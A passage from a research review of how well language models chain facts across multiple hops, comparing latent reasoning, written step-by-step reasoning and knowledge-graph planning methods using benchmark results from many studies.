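Greenblatt ran the first question 128 times on each of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both were right every time. On the second question, Gemini was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were never right. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

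The first result is decisive, but it concerns two facts recalled side by side rather than in a chain. Only the second question requires a model to start another hop from a computed result, and the evidence from that question depends on Gemini. The question is also an easy one, because six is a small number to add and the number of faces on a cube is well known. Gemini scored the 36% reported above on a broader set of such questions.

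The test also departed slightly from the market's terms. Gao had specified that the model should run with random variation turned off, but at that setting Gemini wrote out its reasoning every time. The test instead used a small amount of variation and discarded the attempts in which Gemini wrote out its reasoning. Gemini was right in all 8 remaining attempts.

### How far the results carry

Google provided no way to switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so hidden reasoning could have affected its scores but not Claude's. Greenblatt tried to prevent reasoning by starting the model's reply for it and showing it 20 examples of immediate answers, and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. However, the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and OpenRouter may not always have passed Gemini's reasoning on.

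Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10%. If Gemini had been reasoning this way, it should have done well on four-hop questions, and it did not. Greenblatt also capped replies at 20 tokens, which left little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the cap barely changed the results. The unusual setup could equally have lowered Gemini's scores.

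For knowledge graphs, the narrow range of questions is a bigger limitation. Greenblatt used only a few templates, and most of the chains pass through a number. Numbers may be unusually good bridge entities. A number such as 37 appears many times in training data, both as an answer and as the starting point for another fact, whereas each invented bridge entity in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues appeared in only two facts.

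Greenblatt's questions combine facts in unlikely ways, which makes them hard to answer from memorised pairings but also unlike most paths in a knowledge graph. They link facts through numbers, and many knowledge graphs store an age or an atomic number as a value attached to an entity, with no links leading out of it. A path from a song to its singer to the singer's mother runs through a person instead, and most such people appear in far less text than the number 37.

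Even within this narrow range, Gemini's successes are hard to predict. It correctly named the flower of the state whose place in the order of admission to the Union matches Pushkin's age at death, but failed when the same template began with the atomic number of nickel. Nickel's atomic number is 28, Texas was the 28th state, and its flower is the bluebonnet. None of these facts is obscure. Greenblatt saw no strong pattern in which three-hop questions the model got right.

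### Longer chains in newer models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, can answer some questions with more than three hops without writing out the intermediate steps. One such question starts from Albert Einstein and goes to the city where he was born (Ulm), the longest river through that city (the Danube), and the national capital farthest down that river (Belgrade). It then goes to the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after (Nikola Tesla), the number of letters in his surname (five), and the element with that atomic number (boron). Starting later in the chain gives a question with fewer hops.

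| Where the question starts | Hops to the element | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, and OpenAI's usage data showed no hidden reasoning in any attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, rarely succeeded on anything longer than the shortest version. Astra was right more than half the time at five hops but usually failed at six.

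These are four versions of one question, so they are weak evidence about chains in general. Guessing is also easier here than in Greenblatt's questions, because most surnames have four to eight letters, which leaves only a few likely elements. Guessing could explain some of Astra's 20% at six hops, but it is unlikely to explain the scores of 70% and 62%, especially since Sol scored almost nothing on the same versions.

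Astra is a looped model, which sends text through some of its layers more than once before producing a word. The extra passes may give it more chances to recall a fact that depends on an earlier one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without chain of thought to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate text prediction before fine-tuning. The link to perplexity supports the view that models get better at chaining facts silently as they get better at predicting text, even without specific training for it.

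## The view that models can follow a chain if they write down each step

Once a model writes down a bridge entity, the next hop requires only one-hop recall. On this view, a chain of k hops is a series of k one-hop recalls, so a model that knows the individual facts should be able to produce the whole path.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested how well models answer chains immediately, without writing down the steps, which gives an idea of how much writing could help. They drew 200 chains of each length from one to six hops between popular Wikidata entities, and tested a model on a chain only if it answered every hop correctly as a separate question. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, got 37–64% of two-hop chains right, at most 12% of four-hop chains and 2–6% of six-hop chains.

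Because the models knew every fact, they could in principle have completed nearly all of these chains correctly one hop at a time. Writing down each step could therefore add at most 36 to 63 points at two hops and around 90 at four. Detkov and colleagues did not measure the actual gains because they tested the models only with reasoning switched off.

Writing also helps with more than recall, because a model that writes down each entity only has to take one step at a time. In another test, models had to answer without writing out the steps, but the prompt stated all the facts, with invented names for the entities, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance, even though every link was in the prompt.

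### Better joining or better recall

Written reasoning could raise scores on multi-hop questions by helping a model join facts it can already recall. It could also help the model recall the facts themselves, which would raise scores on one-hop questions too.

Results on the four-hop questions from Gu and colleagues give evidence for both. The table compares accuracy on whole questions with the product of the accuracies on the four separate steps.

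| Model | Whole questions, answered at once | Whole questions, written reasoning | Product of steps, answered at once | Product of steps, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 71% | 42% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 73% | 48% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45% | 73% | 44% | 65% |

Written reasoning made the models better at the individual steps. For example, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the first step rose from 86% to 94%. Judging by the products of the step accuracies, these improvements would be enough to explain the whole gain for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and about three quarters of it for Gemini.

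A different breakdown of the results suggests that joining the steps matters a great deal. Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong when asked separately. When it got none wrong, written reasoning raised accuracy on the whole question by 22 points, from about 60%. Better recall can't explain much of that gain, because the models could already answer every step. The gain shrank with each step the model got wrong and disappeared when it got three wrong.

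The grouping is probably the better guide, since the products don't account for failures to join facts or for lucky guesses. It suggests that writing down each step helps models join facts they have memorized, but does little when most of the facts are missing.

The four answer options also inflate the models' scores. When GPT-5.4 had to supply its own answer, it gave the exact expected wording 23% of the time without written reasoning and 27% with it. Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model, went from 18% to 36%. These scores are too low because exact matching rejects some correct answers, but this test is closer to writing a path from memory, where a model also has no options to choose from.

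### Reasoning on one-hop questions

Gekhman and colleagues studied recall more directly, using questions that mostly can't be broken into steps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. One set contained 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, and the other asked for a product's manufacturer, a musician's label, a book's author or a person's spouse.

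The measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The advantage of reasoning lasted up to 100 attempts and often widened. For Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made already likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew, because repeated attempts without reasoning would eventually produce the same answers.

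About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only a single hop. Gekhman and colleagues compared these with the questions the dataset labels as multi-step or requiring reasoning. They found no evidence that reasoning helped more on the complex questions, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was unclear whether reasoning helped on those at all. They conclude that the gains in their study came mainly from better recall rather than from breaking questions down.

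That conclusion holds for their questions, but it is weak evidence about longer chains. The group of complex questions was small, so the margins of error were wide, and its questions were not matched to the simple ones in other respects. Most of the test questions also needed only one hop, which gave a model few chances to benefit from splitting a question into steps.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* supports the idea that recall is often the obstacle. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. The fact counted as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including questions that gave the second entity and asked for the first. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning.

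Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions. Both matter for paths, which often run through obscure entities and may follow a link in the less familiar direction, such as from a mother to her famous son.

### Extra computation and related facts

Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation, which is why the filler described earlier also improved recall. Gekhman and colleagues found that a single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it many times, so the benefit did not come just from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

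The remaining gain seems to come from what the model writes. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct answer, Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning that stating related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

To test this, they extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning off. For the question about Nepal, the model named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler of similar length. Across both sets of questions, the facts helped considerably more than filler. On the set about manufacturers, labels, authors and spouses, a bare list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning.

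A model that writes out a path may benefit in the same way. "Stevie Wonder" is the starting point for the next hop, but it is also a related fact that could make "Lula" easier to recall. Because writing "Stevie Wonder" could help in both ways, it is hard to say how much of the gain on a multi-hop question comes from splitting the question up.

### Walking down a hierarchy

Some facts sit in a hierarchy, so a model can work towards them through broader categories. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a classification of diseases and medical procedures. The code means "Replacement of indwelling urinary catheter". An ordinary chat model tried to recall the description directly and got it wrong. A reasoning model first recalled the chapter, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99,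 and then the procedure.

They compared eight pairs of models, each with an ordinary version and one trained to reason. One prompt asked only for the answer. A structured prompt told the model to recall the code's general category and structure, then consider each of the four options in turn, but it supplied no medical facts. The scores below are for medical codes.

| Model pair | Ordinary, direct prompt | Reasoning, direct prompt | Ordinary, structured prompt | Reasoning, structured prompt |
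|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54% | 78% | 72% | 79% |
| Kimi-K2 | 60% | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 64% | 63% | 58% |

The ordinary models evidently had much of the missing knowledge, because changing the prompt brought it out. It is less clear that the improvement came from working down the hierarchy. Just asking DeepSeek-V3 to explain its answer raised its score to 63%, and some of the further gain may come from weighing the options one by one. The structured prompt also raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 43% to 57%, level with R1, on PopQA, a set of questions about facts with no hierarchy.

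A separate test comes closer to generating a path through a knowledge graph. The model receives two codes from the international patent classification and has to find the lowest category that contains both. For codes A47L 5/24 and A47L 5/30, for example, that category is A47L 5/22. The first code is one step below A47L 5/22 and the second is two steps below, through A47L 5/28, so the depth of the question is three. Zhang and colleagues scored the model's answer and the paths it wrote, giving credit for naming the right categories and putting them in the right order.

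At depth 2, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 out of 1 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 led from depth 4 onwards, by 0.107 at depth 6. The pattern was the same on DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, where a typical path runs from Psychologist to Person to Animal to Eukaryote. V3 led by 0.083 at depth 2, and R1 led by 0.054 at depth 6.

Reasoning seems to help more on longer paths, but the evidence is limited. Each depth had only 20 patent questions, and the gaps in DBpedia are small. These paths are also easier than most. Each step up a hierarchy follows the same relation, so the model never has to choose one. A code also contains part of its own path, since 57.95 belongs under 57, whereas the title "Superstition" gives no clue to its singer.

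### Training models to recall

R1 and similar models learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The ordinary and reasoning versions of a model may differ in other ways too, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions it could not answer. The entity in each question never appeared close to the answer in a large public text collection, so the model had probably not seen these facts. They then tested it on 208 questions about different relations, which it had also failed to answer even though the facts were common in the collection. Reinforcement learning raised its score on these questions from 0% to 10%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised it to 1%. The training did not contain the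 tested facts, so the model must have become better at recalling facts it already stored.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports a similar gain for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, after reinforcement learning on trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on new trivia questions and from 31% to 35% on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from real Google searches.

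If better recall carried over fully to chains, multi-hop questions should benefit more, because each hop would improve. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by about 14% in relative terms, and the same gain on each of two hops would raise accuracy on the chain by about 29%. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%, a relative gain of 8%. The comparison is rough, because the two sets cover different facts and HotpotQA also includes questions that compare two entities.

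The model's written reasoning did not noticeably improve either. Its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, it often just stated the right answer sooner.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer one-hop questions immediately, without written reasoning. They excluded test questions about facts that appeared in training. Accuracy rose by a relative average of about 27%. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 21% to 34%. Asking the untrained models to think step by step helped less, and not consistently.

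These results weaken the case that reinforcement learning improves recall by teaching models to work through related facts, since Yang and colleagues got large gains from models that wrote only the answer. Part of what looks like better reasoning may be better one-hop recall. The results are still consistent with the finding that written reasoning helps recall, and the results by depth remain the main evidence that models also learn to follow a path.

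The findings conflict somewhat on whether these methods help models recall facts they otherwise could not. Yang and colleagues found that one or two attempts after training often matched 16 or 32 attempts before it, but the trained model's advantage shrank sharply by 256 attempts. They conclude that training mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning lasted, and often grew, up to 100 attempts. Both findings can be right, because the first team changed the model's training and the second changed whether it reasoned before answering.

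Yang and colleagues disagree more directly with Zhang and colleagues about which part of the training matters. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers and did almost as well as with reinforcement learning, which also makes wrong answers less probable. When Yang and colleagues used a similar procedure, Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 27% on Natural Questions, against 34% with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used 208 test questions, so their experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

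### Teaching a model to write whole paths

None of this training specifically required models to produce a path. Misra, dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) had already tried training T5, an older family of Google models, to do so in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models using Soft Prompts*. They first trained two sizes of T5 on a small knowledge graph of 95,000 triples. Given an entity and a relation, the models learned to produce the entity at the other end with about 96% accuracy.

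That helped little with two-hop questions. The larger model, with 11 billion parameters, had its accuracy rise only from 12.9% to 13.5% when it had to give just the final answer.

Misra and colleagues then made random walks through the graph, each following two links from a starting entity. The model received the starting entity and the relations, and had to write the full path. Given "Violet Tendencies; director; place of birth", for example, it had to produce "Violet Tendencies; director; Casper Andreas; place of birth; Sweden". At this stage they trained only a soft prompt, which is 100 lists of numbers placed before the input to steer the model, and left the model's weights unchanged.

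The larger model wrote 58% of unseen paths entirely correctly, and the smaller one, with 770 million parameters, wrote 23% correctly. If the larger model had recalled each triple as reliably as it did in the first stage, it would have got about 92% of the paths right (0.96 × 0.96). Writing down the bridge entity therefore did not make each hop as reliable as recalling a single triple.

The difference in format may be part of the reason, since the model had learned to complete single triples but not to fill in longer paths with several relations already listed. It also had trouble producing the same facts in answer to ordinary English questions, and answered only 44% of one-hop questions correctly even after fine-tuning on that task.

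Misra and colleagues used a separate soft prompt to turn each two-hop question into a starting entity and two relations, then had the model write the path. This raised the larger model's accuracy from 13.5% to 29.4%. That model extracted the right pair of relations 99% of the time but copied the starting entity exactly only 78% of the time. Most of its copying errors came from dropping a middle name or a label such as "(film)". The smaller model scored 8.6% this way, less than the 11.2% it got by answering directly.

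Writing out the path more than doubled the larger model's accuracy, though from a low base. These models are small and old by current standards, and the experiment covered only two hops and 29 relations. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) reports that a newer version of the idea extends to longer chains. The paper trained a model on questions of one to three hops, using paths from a graph to reward its reasoning. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this improved results by 7.5% on four-hop questions and 11.1% on five-hop questions.

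### When a written step is wrong

The main objection to relying on written steps is that an error in a bridge entity carries into every later step. If a model writes that Michael Jackson sang "Superstition", it will probably go on to name Katherine Jackson as the singer's mother. The model recalls the second hop correctly but from the wrong starting point, so nothing in that hop shows that the path is wrong.

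In one example from Misra and colleagues, two versions of the model were asked for the aunt of Christopher Blom Paus. One wrote that his mother was Margrete Laarmann and that her sibling was Kjartan Flóki. The other wrote that his mother was Ulla Blom and that her sibling was Gunnar Blom. Both versions chose relations that can lead to an aunt, but at least one had the wrong mother, and neither reached the expected answer.

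Gu and colleagues measured how much such errors affect later steps. They had models answer the four steps of each question in order, with later steps using either the model's own earlier answers or the correct ones. Without written reasoning, the error rate on the last step was 33% when models used their own answers, 4.7 points higher than when they used the correct ones.

That effect is smaller than one would expect from the objection. Judging by GPT-5.4's accuracy on the separate steps, it would make at least one earlier mistake on more than a third of the questions. But each step had four options, and a model can often pick a sensible one despite a false premise. Some steps also did not depend on the one before. A model writing a path without options would have much less to help it recover from a wrong entity.

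Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its free-form reasoning before answering. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41% of the time when all those facts were correct and 26% of the time when at least one was false. On the questions about manufacturers, labels, authors and spouses, the figures were 71% and 32%.

Most of that difference probably arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts with false facts were still correct less often, but the effect was much smaller. Most of the questions needed only one hop, so the false facts were not necessarily bridge entities. A false bridge entity should cause more errors than an incidental false fact, because the next hop starts from it.

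A model could notice a mistake and go back, but writing "wait" doesn't guarantee that it will. Zhang and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from a Qwen model trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. In 80% of them, the model used the language of self-correction but never really gave up its first guess. In the rest, it considered other answers and then settled on a wrong one.

Choosing among several attempts works somewhat better. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only attempts whose stated facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 28% to 31%, and on their other set from 57% to 60%. But they checked the facts with web search, so this improvement would not come from memory alone.

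## The view that models can outline a path but need the graph to fill it in

One wrong entity can make a written path fail, even if every relation in it is right. Many researchers who work on question answering over knowledge graphs therefore have the model name the relations and a program look up the entities in the graph. To find the mother of the singer of "Superstition", the model only has to produce "singer, then mother", and the graph supplies Stevie Wonder and Lula.

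People who hold this view assume that a model can identify the relations that answer a question more reliably than the entities those relations lead to. That is plausible, because a graph has far fewer relations than entities. Luo and colleagues add that relations change less often, so a plan made only of relations stays usable when the graph changes.

### Planning in Reasoning on Graphs

Most later systems compare themselves with the one Luo and colleagues built in 2023, which works in three stages. A model first reads the question and writes three likely relation paths. A program then starts from the entity in the question and collects every full path in the graph that follows those relations. Finally, the model reads the full paths and answers. If q is the question, G the graph, z a relation path and a an answer, then

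P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

The factor P(z | q) is the planning stage, the only one in which the model works without the graph.

One test question asks what type of government is used in the country with the Northern District. ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country the question meant. The planned path went from the Northern District to its country and then to that country's form of government. The graph filled in Israel as the country and "parliamentary system" as the form of government.

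Without the planning stage, F1 fell from 71 to 50 on WebQSP and from 56 to 34 on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a harder set that extends WebQSP. F1 combines precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it gives).

Another variant skipped the last stage and counted every entity at the end of a retrieved path as an answer. The three plans together usually led to the right answers, but also to many wrong ones. Recall was 80% on WebQSP and 68% on CWQ, while precision was only 47% and 19%.

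Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to produce these plans because, they write, language models have "zero knowledge of the relations contained in KGs" (knowledge graphs). They trained it on the shortest paths in Freebase between the entities in training questions and their answers.

### Relation paths against full paths

Zhao and colleagues tested the view more directly in *Correcting on Graph*, because they scored a model's paths both with and without the graph. They distinguish two things a model could write:

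- a relation path: r₁ → r₂ → … → rₙ
- a full path: e_q –r₁→ e₁ –r₂→ … –rₙ→ e_a

Here e_q is the entity in the question and e_a is the answer. They found that 37.2% of the relation queries a model generated were invalid. They describe such queries as plausible but unable to retrieve anything from the graph.

They blame the missing entities. Once a model has written an entity, that entity's type limits which relations can come next, since a city has a mayor but no spouse. The starting entity matters too. One question asks which film directed by Angelina Jolie featured the actor Goran Kostic. A query that ignores their different roles could return films in which Jolie acted. About 48% of CWQ questions name more than one entity.

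The 37.2% figure does not mean that planning fails on more than a third of questions, because the system from *Reasoning on Graphs* tries three paths per question. In the same study, its paths reached at least one right answer for 88.6% of WebQSP questions.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write full paths from memory. A program then removes every entity except the first, which leaves a query of the form e_q –r₁→ ? –r₂→ … –rₙ→ ?. The program runs this query on Freebase and replaces the model's entities with the ones it finds. This step can correct a wrong entity or add a missing one, but it cannot repair a wrong relation.

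For example, the model gave the nationality of the boxer Khaosai Galaxy as American, but its relation, "people.person.nationality", was right, so running that relation as a query returned Thailand. When asked who played Barbara Gordon, a Batman character, the model wrote correct paths to Melinda McGraw and Hannah Gunn but missed a third actor, Ilyssa Fradin. Running the relations those paths shared as a query found all three actors.

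### Scores with and without the graph

On WebQSP, the paths that the model wrote from memory reached at least one right answer for 91.2% of questions. Correcting them with the graph raised this only to 94.0%, but it raised the share of all right answers that the paths covered from 21.2% to 47.2%.

ChatGPT then read the paths and answered the questions, with these results:

| | WebQSP, model's paths | WebQSP, corrected paths | CWQ, model's paths | CWQ, corrected paths |
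|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80.4% | 79.3% | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| Recall | 61.6% | 81.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |
| F1 | 65.1 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |

On WebQSP, the graph helped almost entirely by adding missing answers. Precision was already about 80% and did not improve, so the typical problem was an incomplete list, as with Barbara Gordon, rather than a false entity, as with Khaosai Galaxy.

The 21.2% figure also makes the model's memory look worse than it is. The researchers normally kept only two candidate paths per question, so the model could reach at most two answers to a question that had ten, whereas a graph query returns every entity at the end of the path. The figure also seems to pool the answers to all questions, which gives more weight to questions with many answers.

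CWQ better shows how much the graph corrects, because 76% of its questions have a single answer, which leaves fewer lists to complete. On CWQ, the graph raised F1 by only about 4 points. Even with correct entities, the system scored far below perfect, partly because the extracted part of Freebase contained no path to the answer for a fifth of the questions. Wrong relations probably explain some of the remaining shortfall, which would make the outline a weak point too.

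Another comparison suggests that the model's paths help a good deal on their own. When ChatGPT received every two-hop path from the graph, with no plan to select among them, its recall was 52% on WebQSP and 38% on CWQ. With the model's uncorrected paths, its recall was 62% and 64%.

### What the fine-tuning supplied

The model's high scores from memory partly reflect what it had just learned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on paths from the same graph they tested it on, to teach it facts as well as the format. The training data came from both WebQSP and CWQ, which extends WebQSP, so some training paths may contain facts that the WebQSP test questions ask about.

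The Barbara Gordon example supports this suspicion. Each path from a character to an actor runs through a coded record, like the one between Theodor Schwann and his university. The model wrote the codes m.0c04kpn and m.0y54_x4, and both matched the graph, so it had probably seen those records during fine-tuning. The 91.2% figure is therefore good evidence that a model can memorise and recite paths, but weaker evidence about what it retains from ordinary training.

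### Factual errors and schema errors

A path can fail because it contains a factual error, such as calling Khaosai Galaxy American, which is false regardless of the graph. Even if the model knows the fact, a path can also fail because it does not match the graph's schema, the set of entity types and relation names that graph uses.

Freebase takes two hops to get from Richard Nixon to his wife, Pat, though most people would think of it as one. The relation "people.person.spouse_s" leads from Nixon to a record coded m.02h98gq, and "people.marriage.spouse" leads from that record to her. Zhao and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason why a model needs fine-tuning before it can plan for a particular graph. A model that wrote only "spouse" would identify the right relationship but produce an invalid query.

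The 37.2% of invalid queries could include both kinds of error, which the study does not separate. The "zero knowledge" remark in *Reasoning on Graphs* is likewise most convincing as a claim about schemas, since a model that knows none of Freebase's labels may still know that people have spouses.

Some systems try to repair schema errors automatically. *KBQA-R1* (2025) compares each relation the model proposes with those the current entity has in the graph. If the best match is only moderately close, the system goes ahead but shows the model other candidates. If the match is poor, the system rejects the proposal and lists nearby relations.

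A third kind of apparent error occurs when the model and the graph give different but defensible answers. Luo and colleagues present one such case as a hallucination. Asked for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, ChatGPT named the St. Louis Cardinals and then Sportsman's Park, their home that season. The expected answer was Busch Stadium, their later home. ChatGPT followed both hops correctly but gave the team's stadium as of 1946.

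*Chain-of-Relations* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) gives another example. When asked who inspired Obama, a model gave answers that included Martin Luther King Jr. and Rosa Parks. Freebase lists only Nipsey Russell, Reinhold Niebuhr and Saul Alinsky, so the model scored zero. The score measures only whether the answers match Freebase's list, so they could still be true.

### How many hops the questions need

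WebQSP and CWQ are standard tests of multi-hop question answering, but most of their questions need only one or two hops. Zhao and colleagues measured the shortest path from the question's entity to an answer:

| Shortest path | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 65.2% | 38.0% |
| 2 hops | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| More than 2 hops | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No path | 4.7% | 19.8% |

Luo and colleagues report similar figures except for the longest paths. They put 20.8% of CWQ questions at three hops or more. The later study found no path for a similar share, so the two studies may have classified many of the same questions differently.

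Even the share of two-hop questions overstates how often a model must combine facts. Finding Nixon's wife takes one fact about the world, but it counts as two hops because the path goes through a marriage record. Finding the actors who played Barbara Gordon also takes one fact but counts as two hops. Zhao and colleagues also left paths of three or more hops out of the fine-tuning data, so their results offer little evidence about whether a model can write a long path from memory.

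### Plans from models without graph training

Other studies used models that had no special training on the graph. In *KARPA*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked such models to draft relation paths of one to three hops. A separate program then found relations in the graph with similar meanings, which the model used to revise its draft. The program matched the revised paths to real ones even when their lengths differed, so "father, then father" could match "grandfather".

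The table shows how often a model's top answer was right, first from memory with written reasoning and then with the KARPA method.

| Model | WebQSP, memory | WebQSP, plan and graph | CWQ, memory | CWQ, plan and graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 79.2% | 28.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.6% | 84.1% | 31.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.9% | 86.0% | 40.5% | 63.6% |

The smallest model with a graph did much better than the largest without one. This fits the view that even a small model can outline a path through facts it has not memorized. However, the scores do not measure the quality of the first drafts, because the model received real relations from the graph before it finalized its plan.

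Fang and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on this view. They replaced the names in WebQSP questions, so that "Where is Jamarcus Russell from?" became "Where is Person A from?" A model can't recall facts about Person A, but it can still plan a path to a birthplace. KARPA's score fell only from 86% to 82%, while the score for *Reasoning on Graphs*, which uses a fine-tuned planner, fell from 78% to 64%.

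The fine-tuned planner was also more sensitive to wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, its score fell from 84% to 74%, while KARPA's fell by less than one point. Besides teaching a model the schema, training on a graph's paths may teach it to associate particular names and phrases with particular relations.

Schema errors affect untrained planning as early as the prompt. KARPA's prompt includes sample plans with Freebase-style labels, and one of them gives "people.person.spouse_s" as a complete one-hop path to Tom's wife. Judging by the Nixon example, that path would end at an unnamed marriage record, so a program that ran the plan exactly as written would not find a person. KARPA's later matching steps can make up for such mistakes.

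### Planning with a short list of relations

Shrestha and Kim (2025) largely removed the problem of labels in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*. They used MetaQA, a set of film questions whose graph has 43,234 entities but only nine relations. In one condition, a model listed the answers from memory. In the other, it was given the names of all nine relations and, in a single call, wrote a plan such as "written_by" and then "has_genre", which a program ran on the graph. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1.

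| Model and task | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, answers from memory | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, plan only | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-30B, answers from memory | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B, plan only | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, plan only | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-4B, plan only, after fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

GPT-5-mini could plan three hops almost as well as one, but it was poor at naming the answers even for one hop. The small Qwen model planned poorly until the researchers fine-tuned it on GPT-5-mini's plans, and then it nearly matched the larger model. This suggests that planning on this graph is easy to transfer between models.

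The task was much easier than planning paths for Freebase. The prompt gave the number of hops and allowed up to two relations at each hop. Nine relations give 9³ = 729 possible three-hop sequences, whereas Freebase's 20 thousand relations give 400 million two-hop sequences, although most of those sequences could not connect. The comparison also put answering from memory at a disadvantage, because the model had to list every answer in the graph. Some questions asked which films had a certain tag, which depends on how people labelled the films in that graph.

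*Less but Sufficient* (2026) gives a less favourable result for plans that a model makes before seeing any facts. On another test, PathQuestion, it compared a path along relations the model named with a small set of facts chosen using prior knowledge of the graph's relations. Compared with that set, accuracy was 12 to 33 points lower with the models' own relations and 23 to 39 points lower with a random path of the right length. The models' plans were therefore of some use, but far from reliable.

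### Questions that do not state the relations

Planning may look easier than it is because many test questions almost spell out the path. One MetaQA question asks who directed the films written by the screenwriter of "To Catch a Thief". A planner only has to translate "screenwriter", "written" and "directed" into the graph's labels.

Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, argue that this overlap in wording makes planning systems look more capable than they are. They wrote 1,055 multiple-choice questions of two to six hops that do not name the relations. One example is "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?" The intended path goes from Andrew to his father, his father's father, a medical condition, and finally the class of hereditary disorders. They expect a planner to start from "medical condition" or "cause of death" instead, because the question does not mention a father.

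Their own method shows the model all the candidate relation chains around the starting entity and has it choose among complete chains. It beat six earlier systems, including KARPA, by 9 to 18 points. Models are evidently better at recognising a suitable path than at drafting one without seeing the graph.

However, a question can have other sensible paths besides the intended one. A family history can equally run through Andrew's mother, so a planner that chose her would have understood the question but might still miss the expected disease. The less the wording reveals about the relations, the more the task resembles path finding, where models also tend to invent links.

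### Evidence that models can fill in more themselves

*KnowPath*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), provides the strongest evidence against a sharp division between relations and entities. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write triples from memory about the entities in a question, then join them into a full path to the answer. Their complete system uses these paths to guide a search of Freebase, but they also tested each part separately. The table shows how often the top answer was right.

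| | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39.2% | 66.7% |
| Model's own triples and paths, no graph search | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Graph search without the model's paths | 67.3% | 84.5% |
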